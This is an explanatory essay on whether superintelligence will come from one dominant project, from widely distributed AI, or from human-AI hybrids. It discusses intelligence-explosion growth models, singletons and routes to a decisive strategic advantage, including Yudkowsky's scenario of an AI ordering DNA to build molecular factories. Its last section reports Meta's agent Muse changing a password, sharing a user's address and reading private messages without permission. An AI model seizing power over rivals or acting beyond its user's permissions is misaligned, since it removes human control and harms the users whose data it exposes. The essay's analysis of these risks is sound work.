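# Centralised, distributed and hybrid paths to superintelligence

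## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Writers usually place it one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task people routinely do. Two pictures of superintelligence dominate public discussion. In one, a single machine or project runs from one place and outthinks everyone else. In the other, AI is a tool that makes many people more capable. A third, less discussed possibility is that AI spreads through firms, markets and governments until people and machines together can do things that neither could do separately.

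On 30 July 2025, Meta presented the centralised and distributed paths as rival programmes. In an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals, arguing that people following their own aspirations have always driven progress. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to unnamed others in the industry, that superintelligence should be "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work" while humanity lives on a dole of its output.

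Meta announced that it would build the "massive infrastructure" itself, deliver the technology to billions of people through its own products, and be careful about what it released as open source. One company would train and run the system, and users would decide only what to do with it, so the plan does not fit a simple choice between one big system and many small ones.

The public contrast runs together three questions. Production is about who builds the AI. Capability is about where the ability sits. Direction is about who decides what to use it for. An arrangement can be centralised on one of these and distributed on another, as four cases show. (Open-weight models, in the third case, are ones whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them.)

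| | One laboratory's model serves a billion users | One operator runs a model as thousands of copies | Many owners run open-weight models | A government agency decides with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Production** | Centralised: one laboratory | Centralised: one developer | Centralised: a few developers train the models | Distributed: outside suppliers and the agency's own staff |
| **Capability** | Centralised: the laboratory's servers | Distributed over the copies, though one operator owns them all | Distributed: each owner has a working model | Distributed: officials, records and software each hold a part |
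| **Direction** | Distributed: each user picks the tasks, within the laboratory's rules | Centralised: the operator assigns the work | Distributed: each owner decides | Centralised: the agency, under its legal mandate |

Meta's complaint about its rivals concerns only the bottom row, and its own plan belongs in the first column. In that column, even the bottom row is only partly distributed. A laboratory that serves a billion people can refuse tasks, change the model overnight or cut off a customer, so its users direct the system only as far as the laboratory allows.

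The middle row is the hardest to fill in because the answer depends on whether one counts owners or running systems. The thousands of copies in the second column have a single owner, but they are thousands of running systems. The laboratory in the first column also runs many systems, since serving a billion people takes a great many copies at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, raises the same difficulty when it notes that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances that interact with the world in parallel. Copying a program can reproduce its memory as well as its code, and identical copies can pool what they learn, including the raw updates from training, so a crowd of copies can stay much closer to one mind than a crowd of people could. Counting owners is probably the better default for questions about power, but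 the number of running systems matters more when the question is what happens if one copy fails or misbehaves.

In a fully centralised scenario, one system, project or small group both holds most of the advanced capability and directs it. In a distributed scenario, many independent people, organisations or AI systems hold comparable capability. Ten thousand copies of an AI system run by one operator are not independent in this sense, because they will all change course together if the operator tells them to.

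The agency in the fourth column fits neither description well. An official deciding a benefits claim may use a statute, a case file, a colleague's experience and a model's estimate, and the decision gets worse if any of these is missing. This is a small example of a hybrid system, in which people, institutions and AI components work together so closely that the whole has abilities no part has alone.

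### Two lines of descent

Both of the familiar pictures go back to the 1960s. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. *Augmenting Human Intellect*, by the engineer Engelbart (1962), worked out how tools, language, methods and training together raise what a person can do. The other picture comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good meant a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence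 explosion" to follow. This mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement: AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), brought the two pictures together. It listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes superhuman by itself, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge grouped the network and interface routes under "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely much easier than pure AI, because human brains already contain evolution's solutions to the hardest problems.

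The augmentation line has never been purely decentralised. Licklider did not expect each person to own a machine, because computers in 1960 were too fast and too costly to be tied to a single user. He imagined a network of shared "thinking centers", part library and part computer, which individuals would reach over leased wires. This arrangement fits the first column of the table and predates Meta's letter by 65 years. He also conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after a "fairly long interim" of partnership between people and computers. Based on an Air Force study group's estimate, he allowed 15 years for using the partnership, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His evidence that people needed such help was thin, as he admitted. It came from a log of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went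 on getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs.

Augmentation is the use of AI or any other tool to extend what a person can do, while the person still chooses the goals. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined it as increasing someone's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the understanding they need and derive solutions. He argued that the added intelligence belongs to the whole system of a person and the language, artefacts and methods they have trained in, not to the person alone. To gauge how much the tool contributes, his group tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and he asked how commerce and government would have developed in a civilisation that had no better pen. Engelbart's augmented individual is already a hybrid system on the smallest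 scale, with one person and no institution.

Licklider was stricter about what counted as partnership. He refused to call some large control systems of his day symbiotic, because the people in them mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate and were "there more to help than to be helped". The distinction also applies to hybrids, because an organisation can keep the same staff and software while its people gradually go from being helped by the software to helping it.

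Augmentation also raises the question of who gets it. One reader of Vinge's draft pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge had hoped that augmentation would be clearly safer than building AI, but he ended up sure only that people should consider it and that it might give them more options.

### How high the bar stands

"More intelligent than people" can mean several things. Vinge called a mind like ours running very fast "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would require a different kind of mind, and he doubted that speed alone could produce it. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight.

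The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and added a collective form. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. The EA Forum defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, such collectives do best on work that splits into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve the collective.

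Only the collective form is defined as having many parts, which could be people, AI systems or both. If today's companies and research communities count as cognitive systems, the definition excludes them all, however far they outperform any one person.

Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against organisations. They define AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, at the median level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence has to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, which rules out programs like AlphaGo that are superhuman only in one domain, in its case Go. As a yardstick, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine should reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time, which means outdoing hundreds of thousands of person-years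 of expert work in about a year. They fix the technology at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so a bar set relative to humans would otherwise keep moving. A large enough group with no limit on its tools could also build a superintelligence first and then hand it the problem.

Whether a hybrid counts as something new depends on the standard used for superintelligence. If the standard is doing far better than one person across most fields, a large university already meets it, with or without AI, and calling it superintelligent adds little. To outperform tens of thousands of experts with 2010 tools, an organisation of people and AI has to achieve something that such organisations could not achieve before, and the AI has to be a large part of the reason. A hybrid could meet this second standard on performance alone, but Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as an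 artificial general intelligence, so it is unclear whether they would count a system in which people still do a real share of the thinking.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent only if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. Superintelligence and useful human work could then never coexist. They rejected this definition, partly because it could set a much higher bar if people can use AI to amplify themselves far into the superintelligent range. They also argued that people who can no longer contribute any cognitive work would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete. This second argument is weaker because it shifts from what people can contribute to who directs the system, and it assumes that people will keep directing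 it.

### Who is in charge

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to the extreme case of centralised direction, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a sufficiently powerful machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces on everyone else. Bostrom wrote that it "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does. A world with an open-weight model in every household could still be a singleton, if some authority above the households could always overrule them.

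The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several comparably powerful actors or systems coexist. A multipolar world need not have many machines. If three governments each had one giant system, the world would be multipolar even though AI was highly centralised within each country. A multipolar world could become a singleton if one party gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. A singleton could also form slowly and by consent. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would form eventually, and cited the long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international institutions.

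The question of who directs the work also arises within a single task. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. Agents make it hard to say where augmentation ends. Engelbart used the example of writing a memo, and noticed that besides planning, composing and distributing it, somebody has to decide which of these to do and when. He called this the executive capability. A writer using a word processor still makes all of these decisions, but an agent told to get the memo written and agreed takes over most of them. The person who gave the instruction has then chosen the goal but few of the steps.

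Whether the agent then does what that person wanted is a question of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Good already recognised this problem in the passage Vinge quotes, where he says the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But developers and users can want different things. A laboratory's assistant that declines a customer's request because the laboratory forbids it is aligned with the laboratory but not with the customer.

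## The case that one system or project comes to dominate

The argument for a single winner takes Good's intelligence explosion and adds a claim about competition. Its holders reason as follows:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do that research faster, so each generation brings the next one sooner.
3. The first project to close this loop, with its own AI doing most of the work of improving its AI, gains a growing lead over everyone else.
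4. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The project, or its AI, uses that advantage to keep rivals from catching up, and the world becomes a singleton.

Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, calls this view "AI monotheism" and thinks that much of the talk of a national AI race, and the valuations of AI companies, rest on it. In a darker version of the view, the first AGI is misaligned and kills everyone. The two versions differ over whether the people who ran the winning project still control anything afterwards.

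The argument depends on step 3, which assumes that gains stay with the project that makes them, and step 4, which assumes that a lead in thinking turns into power over the physical world. Someone can accept that AI will improve itself very fast and still reject the conclusion by rejecting either assumption.

Step 1 is already partly true. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists AI systems that have found better training algorithms, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, helped write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The paper treats these as minor examples of partial automation.

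### How fast the loop could run

For step 2, Bostrom's 2014 book offers a simple relation. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his fourth chapter, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether by human researchers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities, as Benthall (2017) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, so the relation describes the shape of growth but cannot predict dates.

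If only outside researchers work on the system, at a steady rate and against constant recalcitrance, its intelligence grows linearly. When the system also contributes, optimisation power is αI + β in Benthall's notation, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is its own contribution and β is everyone else's. With constant recalcitrance k, the growth rate is (αI + β)/k, which rises with I, so growth becomes exponential. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, because the easy discoveries are made first, the two increases cancel and growth settles back to linear.

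Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Suppose recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, and the first doubling takes a year. The second takes six months, the third takes three, and the resulting hyperbolic curve reaches infinity after two years. Nobody expects a real system to reach infinity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the point where the curve becomes vertical as the point where the model must stop describing reality.

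These shapes matter for step 3 because they determine what happens to a head start. For example, a rival could be on the same curve as the leader but three months behind.

| Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Growth | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Linear | Shrinks towards one |
| Rises with intelligence | Rises equally fast | Linear | Shrinks towards one |
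| Rises with intelligence | Constant | Exponential | Stays the same |
| Rises with intelligence | Falls as intelligence rises | Faster than exponential | Keeps growing |

If capability grows exponentially, doubling every year, the leader stays 19 per cent ahead. On the hyperbolic curve above, the leader starts about 13 per cent ahead, is twice as capable as its rival after 21 months, and is six times as capable 18 days before the two years are up. So self-improvement alone does not produce the growing lead of step 3, at least if the lead is measured as a ratio. The leader needs either faster-than-exponential growth or a better growth curve that its rivals cannot follow.

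Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably be low around human level. A project could buy far more hardware, a machine that read the whole internet might quickly become much better, and one last missing insight might be enough to make the rest of the system work. Meanwhile, optimisation power would rise, first because success attracts money and then because the system passes the "crossover", his term for the point after which most of its improvement comes from its own work. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

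The guide's author doubted this, mainly because crossover could be a long way off. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent about 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, the company would save only 0.05 per cent of their working time to spend on the next improvement. To reach crossover, a project must supply most of its own inputs, and few organisations come close. A comment under the guide adds that a system would surely use up cheap hardware and ready-made text on its way to human level, so neither would be left to fuel a sudden jump. Later events support the comment on text. Developers already train their models on so much of it that Genewein and colleagues list a shortage of high-quality data among the possible blockers, though they think developers may overcome it with data that AI systems generate themselves.

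Benthall goes further, arguing that self-improvement must meet rising recalcitrance in prediction, a skill that nearly every other task requires. He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them on data. By rewriting itself, it can make its updates more accurate until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to pick better priors, since anything it learned about which were better would count as data. More data and better hardware have to come from outside. These limits are real, but Benthall does not show that actual systems are anywhere near them, and a project with money can buy data and hardware as well as rewrite its own code. His point about outside inputs is stronger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grew roughly tenfold a year over the past decade, multiplying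 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. Self-improvement purely in software would directly speed up only the gains from algorithms.

Growth also depends on how long each trip round the loop takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. The paper proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for instance if the exponent itself grew exponentially, and this would be enough to widen a lead. But once developers can no longer shorten the time it takes to design, train and test a new system, the super-exponential phase probably ends. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the effect of generation time with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Each fission led on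 average to 1.0006 further fissions, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same multiplication factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Whether the gains stay with the project

Poorer countries often grow faster than the most advanced one, even though the leader ought to pull further ahead if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. Yudkowsky explains this by the ease with which knowledge crosses borders. China was growing faster than Australia when he wrote because it could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, left chimpanzees behind because none of their genetic improvements passed into the chimpanzee gene pool. He asks which case AI projects will resemble.

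At one extreme, which Yudkowsky calls a local takeoff, a few secretive projects run AI systems so different that an improvement to one is useless to the rest. One project finds a basic algorithmic improvement, keeps it to itself, and sees its system's capability rise sharply late in the process. A rival that was seven days behind is now a technological era behind, and the leader can shut it down or restrict its growth. At the other extreme, many projects run similar systems and sell improvements to each other, because selling an innovation earns more than using it privately. Projects that fall behind can catch up cheaply, and most of the pressure to improve any one system comes from the economy around it. The world as a whole may still grow explosively, but no single part can do so alone. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long debate on this question, expects something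 closer to the second extreme.

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected very high returns on self-improvement, and high enough returns would override all the other conditions. He gave an extreme example, which he did not himself believe, of a project that becomes superintelligent five seconds after finding some trick. No rival would find the trick in the same five seconds, and the project would have no reason to sell it. He gave less weight to his second reason, which was that the AI designs of his day were varied and incompatible. He admitted that open-source chess programs had sped up progress in chess by sharing improvements, and this made him take the global version somewhat more seriously.

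The case is much weaker without rapid growth. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show, by historical analogy, that one project could still come to dominate in a slower transition. The Industrial Revolution is an awkward precedent because, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, it concentrated power in a few leading nations, never just one, and they kept one another in check. He later added a note saying that he had "made a big mistake" in his original argument.

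### From a lead in thinking to power over the world

A decisive strategic advantage is a demanding standard, since its holder must be able to dominate the whole world. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) asked whether the United States met it in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. One thought the United States could have gained control of the world by immediately attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and that a few bombs would not have defeated it.

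Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the holder of such an advantage could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and block rival superintelligence projects by sabotage, persuasion or force. Forethought labels this list speculative. It also expects a government to fare better than a company, because a government can monitor a company on its territory and seize it before it becomes too strong.

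The main objection is that thinking is only one input to power. Factories take time to build, experiments run at the speed of chemistry and biology, and a laboratory depends on suppliers, electricity and staff who can refuse to cooperate. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that faster thought would soon have to wait for these slower processes. In the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that if a project with a budget of a billion dollars became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. With a thousandfold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. War also needs large investments in people and equipment, so he thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anyone. A project that spent a hundred times as much would need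 only a hundredth of the gain to reach the same size. Forethought notes that other countries could also threaten war, or withhold components needed to make chips, until the leader gave them a copy of the model.

Those who hold the view reply that the winner need not do everything itself, because it can buy what it lacks and work through other people. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. In the *Superintelligence 7* thread, someone objected that the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs and Incas had relied on local rebels. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have such help too, perhaps as strategic adviser to one side in a world war. The winner also may not have to outproduce its opponents if it can make their weapons useless. The blogger thezvi, in *On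 MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, presumes that sufficiently strong AI could upend nuclear deterrence. If *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is right that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, the leader's weapons would soon be decades ahead of everyone else's.

The molecular route looks the weakest of these. In Yudkowsky's story, predicting protein structure is the step that leads to nanotechnology, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and no molecular factories followed. Persuasion and alliance are harder to dismiss because they need hardly any new industry, but they work best on people who do not expect them. Christiano granted that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do well in all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but said he would be quite surprised if the world were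 still unprepared when human-level AI looked plausible. The reply therefore relies on surprise as well as speed. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives one reason surprise is possible: the early stages of self-improvement might need few outside inputs and so be hard to detect.

### Expecting a singleton and wanting one

The argument so far is a prediction. Bostrom's prediction that a singleton will eventually form is less specific, because it does not depend on AI or on one project winning. Someone can believe either prediction and dread the result. Others doubt that any one project will come to dominate, but would like governments to create a single authority by agreement.

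Bostrom gives the main reason for wanting a singleton, which is that a good one could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent powers. In an AI race, for example, every developer might prefer to go slowly and test more, but any that did so alone would risk falling behind, and a promise to slow down is unreliable without someone to enforce it. Dangerous technologies pose a similar problem, because a ban on an engineered virus fails if a single country ignores it. A singleton could enforce both agreements because it would have authority over all the competitors. The argument applies only to singletons "of a good type" and does not show how to ensure that the one that forms is good.

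Yudkowsky suggested that if the balance between local and global takeoff is close enough for policy to tip it, it might be feasible to give one "nice" project enough money, computing power and talent to stay ahead of its less careful rivals and later become a singleton. But he thought caution would also slow such a project down. It would want its AI to prove that each change to itself preserved the AI's goals, so it would have to wait for a more capable AI before allowing self-improvement, while less restrained competitors went ahead.

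More recent advocates focus on states. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later, which would speed up every branch of science and so give a decisive military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he therefore argues that China is still in the race, that the survival of the free world is at stake, and that democracies must keep their lead over authoritarian powers.

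Forethought has a similar worry about power. The first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, in which case its internal rules could become the world's constitution. A company's rules would serve poorly, because an AI aligned to a chief executive would make that person close to a dictator. A single government could turn authoritarian with nobody inside the project able to oppose it. Forethought therefore favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, under an interim agreement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. Each country's share of the vote would be weighted and fixed in advance, so that none could take control by increasing its population, including its digital citizens. Forethought holds these views weakly. It claims only that the danger of an accidental world government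 makes these features more desirable, and leaves open whether they are best overall.

Forethought prefers a project limited to democracies over one open to every country, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up so much power. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people matters far more than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. The excluded countries might respond by stealing the model, cutting corners on safety to catch up, or bombing the project, so Forethought would offer them major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Authoritarian states would still have little formal say, and they would have to rely on promises that the project, if it succeeded, would be strong enough to break.

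## The case for spreading AI as an aid to many people

If one project wins, everyone outside it depends on its goodwill. Supporters of wide distribution therefore want to give capable AI to so many people that no single project can dictate terms to the rest. Most of them see this as a goal more than a prediction, and some expect AI to concentrate power unless people deliberately build it differently. They argue from what people know, how rivals restrain each other, and what gives workers their bargaining power.

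### Knowledge of aims and circumstances

Engelbart's programme left the choice of goals to the person using the tools. Drago and Laine (2025) defend this approach in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* with an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge an economy needs is never all in one place, because each person holds a few incomplete and often contradictory pieces of it. One resident might keep hearing from neighbours that they want a coffee shop, while a superintelligent corporation could miss that demand. A central AI would need a camera on every corner and a microphone on every person to plan as well as all these people do together.

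AI assistants could supply much of that local knowledge. In a 2025 letter, Meta predicted that glasses that see and hear what their wearer sees and hears would become people's main computing devices. Fortune (2026) describes them as part of a service that can reportedly collect audio continuously and photos every few seconds. A company running such a service for billions of people could learn local facts that no planner has ever had. Drago and Laine concede that AI will make central planning more effective and, in a footnote, that someone could take over the world without being able to run it well. Hayek's argument therefore gives reason to expect that a singleton would govern badly, but little reason to think that none will form.

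The argument from conflicting aims is stronger. Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026) that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to put some ahead of others. Even a planner who knew everything about people's circumstances would have to decide whose aims to put first.

People have to settle some aims together, such as where a town should build houses. *Plurality*, a 2024 book by the economist Glen Weyl and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, with many co-authors, therefore pays as much attention to groups as to individuals. It proposes building technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. One example is Polis, which Taiwan used in 2015 when deciding how to regulate Uber. Participants post short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply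 to them. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that win support across the groups, which gives officials a starting point for rules. Giving every resident a private assistant would not produce this result, so *Plurality* gives shared institutions a part in directing the technology.

### Rivals who check one another

Zuckerberg's main argument is about the balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and expects people who have AI to restrain companies and governments as well as each other.

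The example works partly because courts already exist and both sides obey the judges. In other fields, equal access may not make people safer, especially where attacking is easier than defending. The example also works only if the two lawyers are about equally good, which depends on how much computing power each side can buy.

Recursive self-improvement is a harder problem, as Zuckerberg recognises. He writes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity, and so have more than everyone else combined. He suggests that several laboratories might reach this stage at about the same time. He also wants Meta and other companies to commit the significant majority of their computing power to people's own goals. But some systems may get far more intelligence than others from the same computing power. If one per cent of the world's computing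 power became 100 times as effective, it would slightly outweigh the other 99 per cent. The commitment would preserve the balance only if the laboratories also passed the efficiency gains on to the systems that serve the public, which Zuckerberg does not promise.

The balance-of-power argument, like the case for a single winner, depends on the speed of self-improvement. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Drago and Laine, explains why in a footnote. If a rogue AI would improve itself extremely fast, the priority is to reduce the chance that anyone creates one. If it would improve more slowly, it would have a harder time taking over a world in which many others also had capable AI.

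### Keeping people worth paying

The bargaining argument is that powerful organisations look after ordinary people partly because they depend on their work. Some governments funded by oil neglect their citizens because their income does not depend on the citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) fear that AI will put most governments and companies in the same position.

Drago and Laine imagine a firm in 2030 that can buy an AI system for $10,000 a year per job, at least 80 per cent less than a junior employee costs. The system does any task 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better. At first the firm hires fewer juniors. Later it stops hiring them, lays off the rest, and automates the layers above until only the top executives remain. In a few firms, the board replaces the executives too. Each step makes sense for a firm whose competitors are doing the same. They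 expect regulation, unions and cautious managers to slow the process, and they apply the scenario only to large white-collar firms.

Drago and Laine's remedy is to build AI that makes people's work more valuable instead of replacing it. A developer can split an agent's job into setting goals, understanding the situation, planning and acting, then automate some of these parts and leave the rest to a person. In the long run, Drago and Laine want each agent to belong to one person and draw on that person's taste and local knowledge. The person would receive the income and pay the tax on it.

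This arrangement lasts only while the person contributes something that a buyer cannot get directly from the AI company. If the company can learn from an agent's records what made the agent useful, it can sell the same ability to everyone. So the bargaining argument holds only if Hayek's argument remains true and people keep control of their data.

Drago and Laine want augmentation to give people time to acquire a share of the AI economy and democracies time to write new rules, but they do not claim it will protect people forever. The amount of time available now looks less certain. In 2025 they used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to estimate that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The length of task that AI could manage was then doubling about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber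 capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) put the doubling time at that success rate at 4.2 months, which would cut the seven years to about four. Drago and Laine did expect AI to take longer to master vague tasks that need a lot of context than METR's clearly defined ones.

Both leading versions of the case come from people with a commercial interest in it. Drago and Laine said in 2025 that they planned to tune AI models to individuals, and by that September Drago had co-founded the company Workshop Labs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). This interest is a reason to check the promised product against the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

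### Spreading defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, supports distributing AI but doubts that distribution is enough. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) sets out "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not give more power to a central authority. He thinks these two conditions support each other because free societies do best when defence is easy. He expects easy attack to lead to a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

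He illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught two earlier outbreaks. When a third looks likely, pocket air testers receive a software update that lets them detect the new virus, and open-source instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. People wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. About 60 per cent cooperate, which is enough to end the outbreak because air filters have already reduced transmission. Nobody has to order a lockdown, and most of the equipment would be of little use to an attacker.

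Meta also wants defenders to be stronger than attackers, but it expects their advantage to come mainly from more computing power and sometimes from better models. Zuckerberg would give the public broad capabilities and treats restrictions on those capabilities as a step towards centralisation. Buterin is more selective about what to accelerate. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI without favouring defence for having no answer if attackers gain the advantage or if AI systems come to overpower people in general.

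The two also disagree about slowing AI down. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk. Buterin would make users, and probably the companies that deploy and develop AI, legally liable for the harm it does. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks liable, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation each week. This central off switch would be in tension with decentralisation, but the signatures would apply to every chip or to none, so the signatories could not use them to favour one company or country.

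Buterin prefers tools that respond constantly to their user, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", to systems that run by themselves. Meta is building an agent that will work around the clock. In Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calls Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asks instead for controllable tools and a pause in advanced AI development. He and Meta's Zuckerberg both claim to be defending individual empowerment, but they disagree about which kind of AI to build.

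### What a personal agent would have to do

The case for Meta's version depends on an agent that pursues its user's goals rather than its maker's interests, keeps the user's data private and is cheap enough for everyone to use. Meta released its first attempt at such an agent, Muse, to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Muse can book travel, send emails and negotiate on its user's behalf. Weeks later, The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reported 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users.

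**The user's goals.** Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, within legal and safety limits. He complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to prospective parents because it considered standardised tests unethical. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) adds that each person decides how much access the agent gets. But Meta still sets the safety limits, and Muse has sometimes ignored the limits set by users. In tests, it changed someone's password without permission. After the launch, also without permission, it gave one user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace and read another user's private messages. These failures show that an agent can share its user's goals and still take steps the user hasn't allowed, which is a separate problem from imposed values.

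**Privacy.** Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information, and compares it with WhatsApp's encryption. The comparison is loose, because WhatsApp's servers only pass on messages they cannot read, while an agent has to read its user's data to use it. AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* describes the present version. Each user gets a virtual machine, a separate simulated computer in Meta's data centre. A program called Sentinel checks everything the agent tries to send to the internet. The agent never receives real passwords, and it uses a one-time card number for each purchase the user approves.

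This design keeps each user's data separate, but only company policy restricts what Meta's employees can see. Meta plans a Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key held by the user, but had not released it by mid-October. It has promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but has not said when. The Confidential VM would protect users' data only from Meta, and would not stop an agent from giving an address to a stranger.

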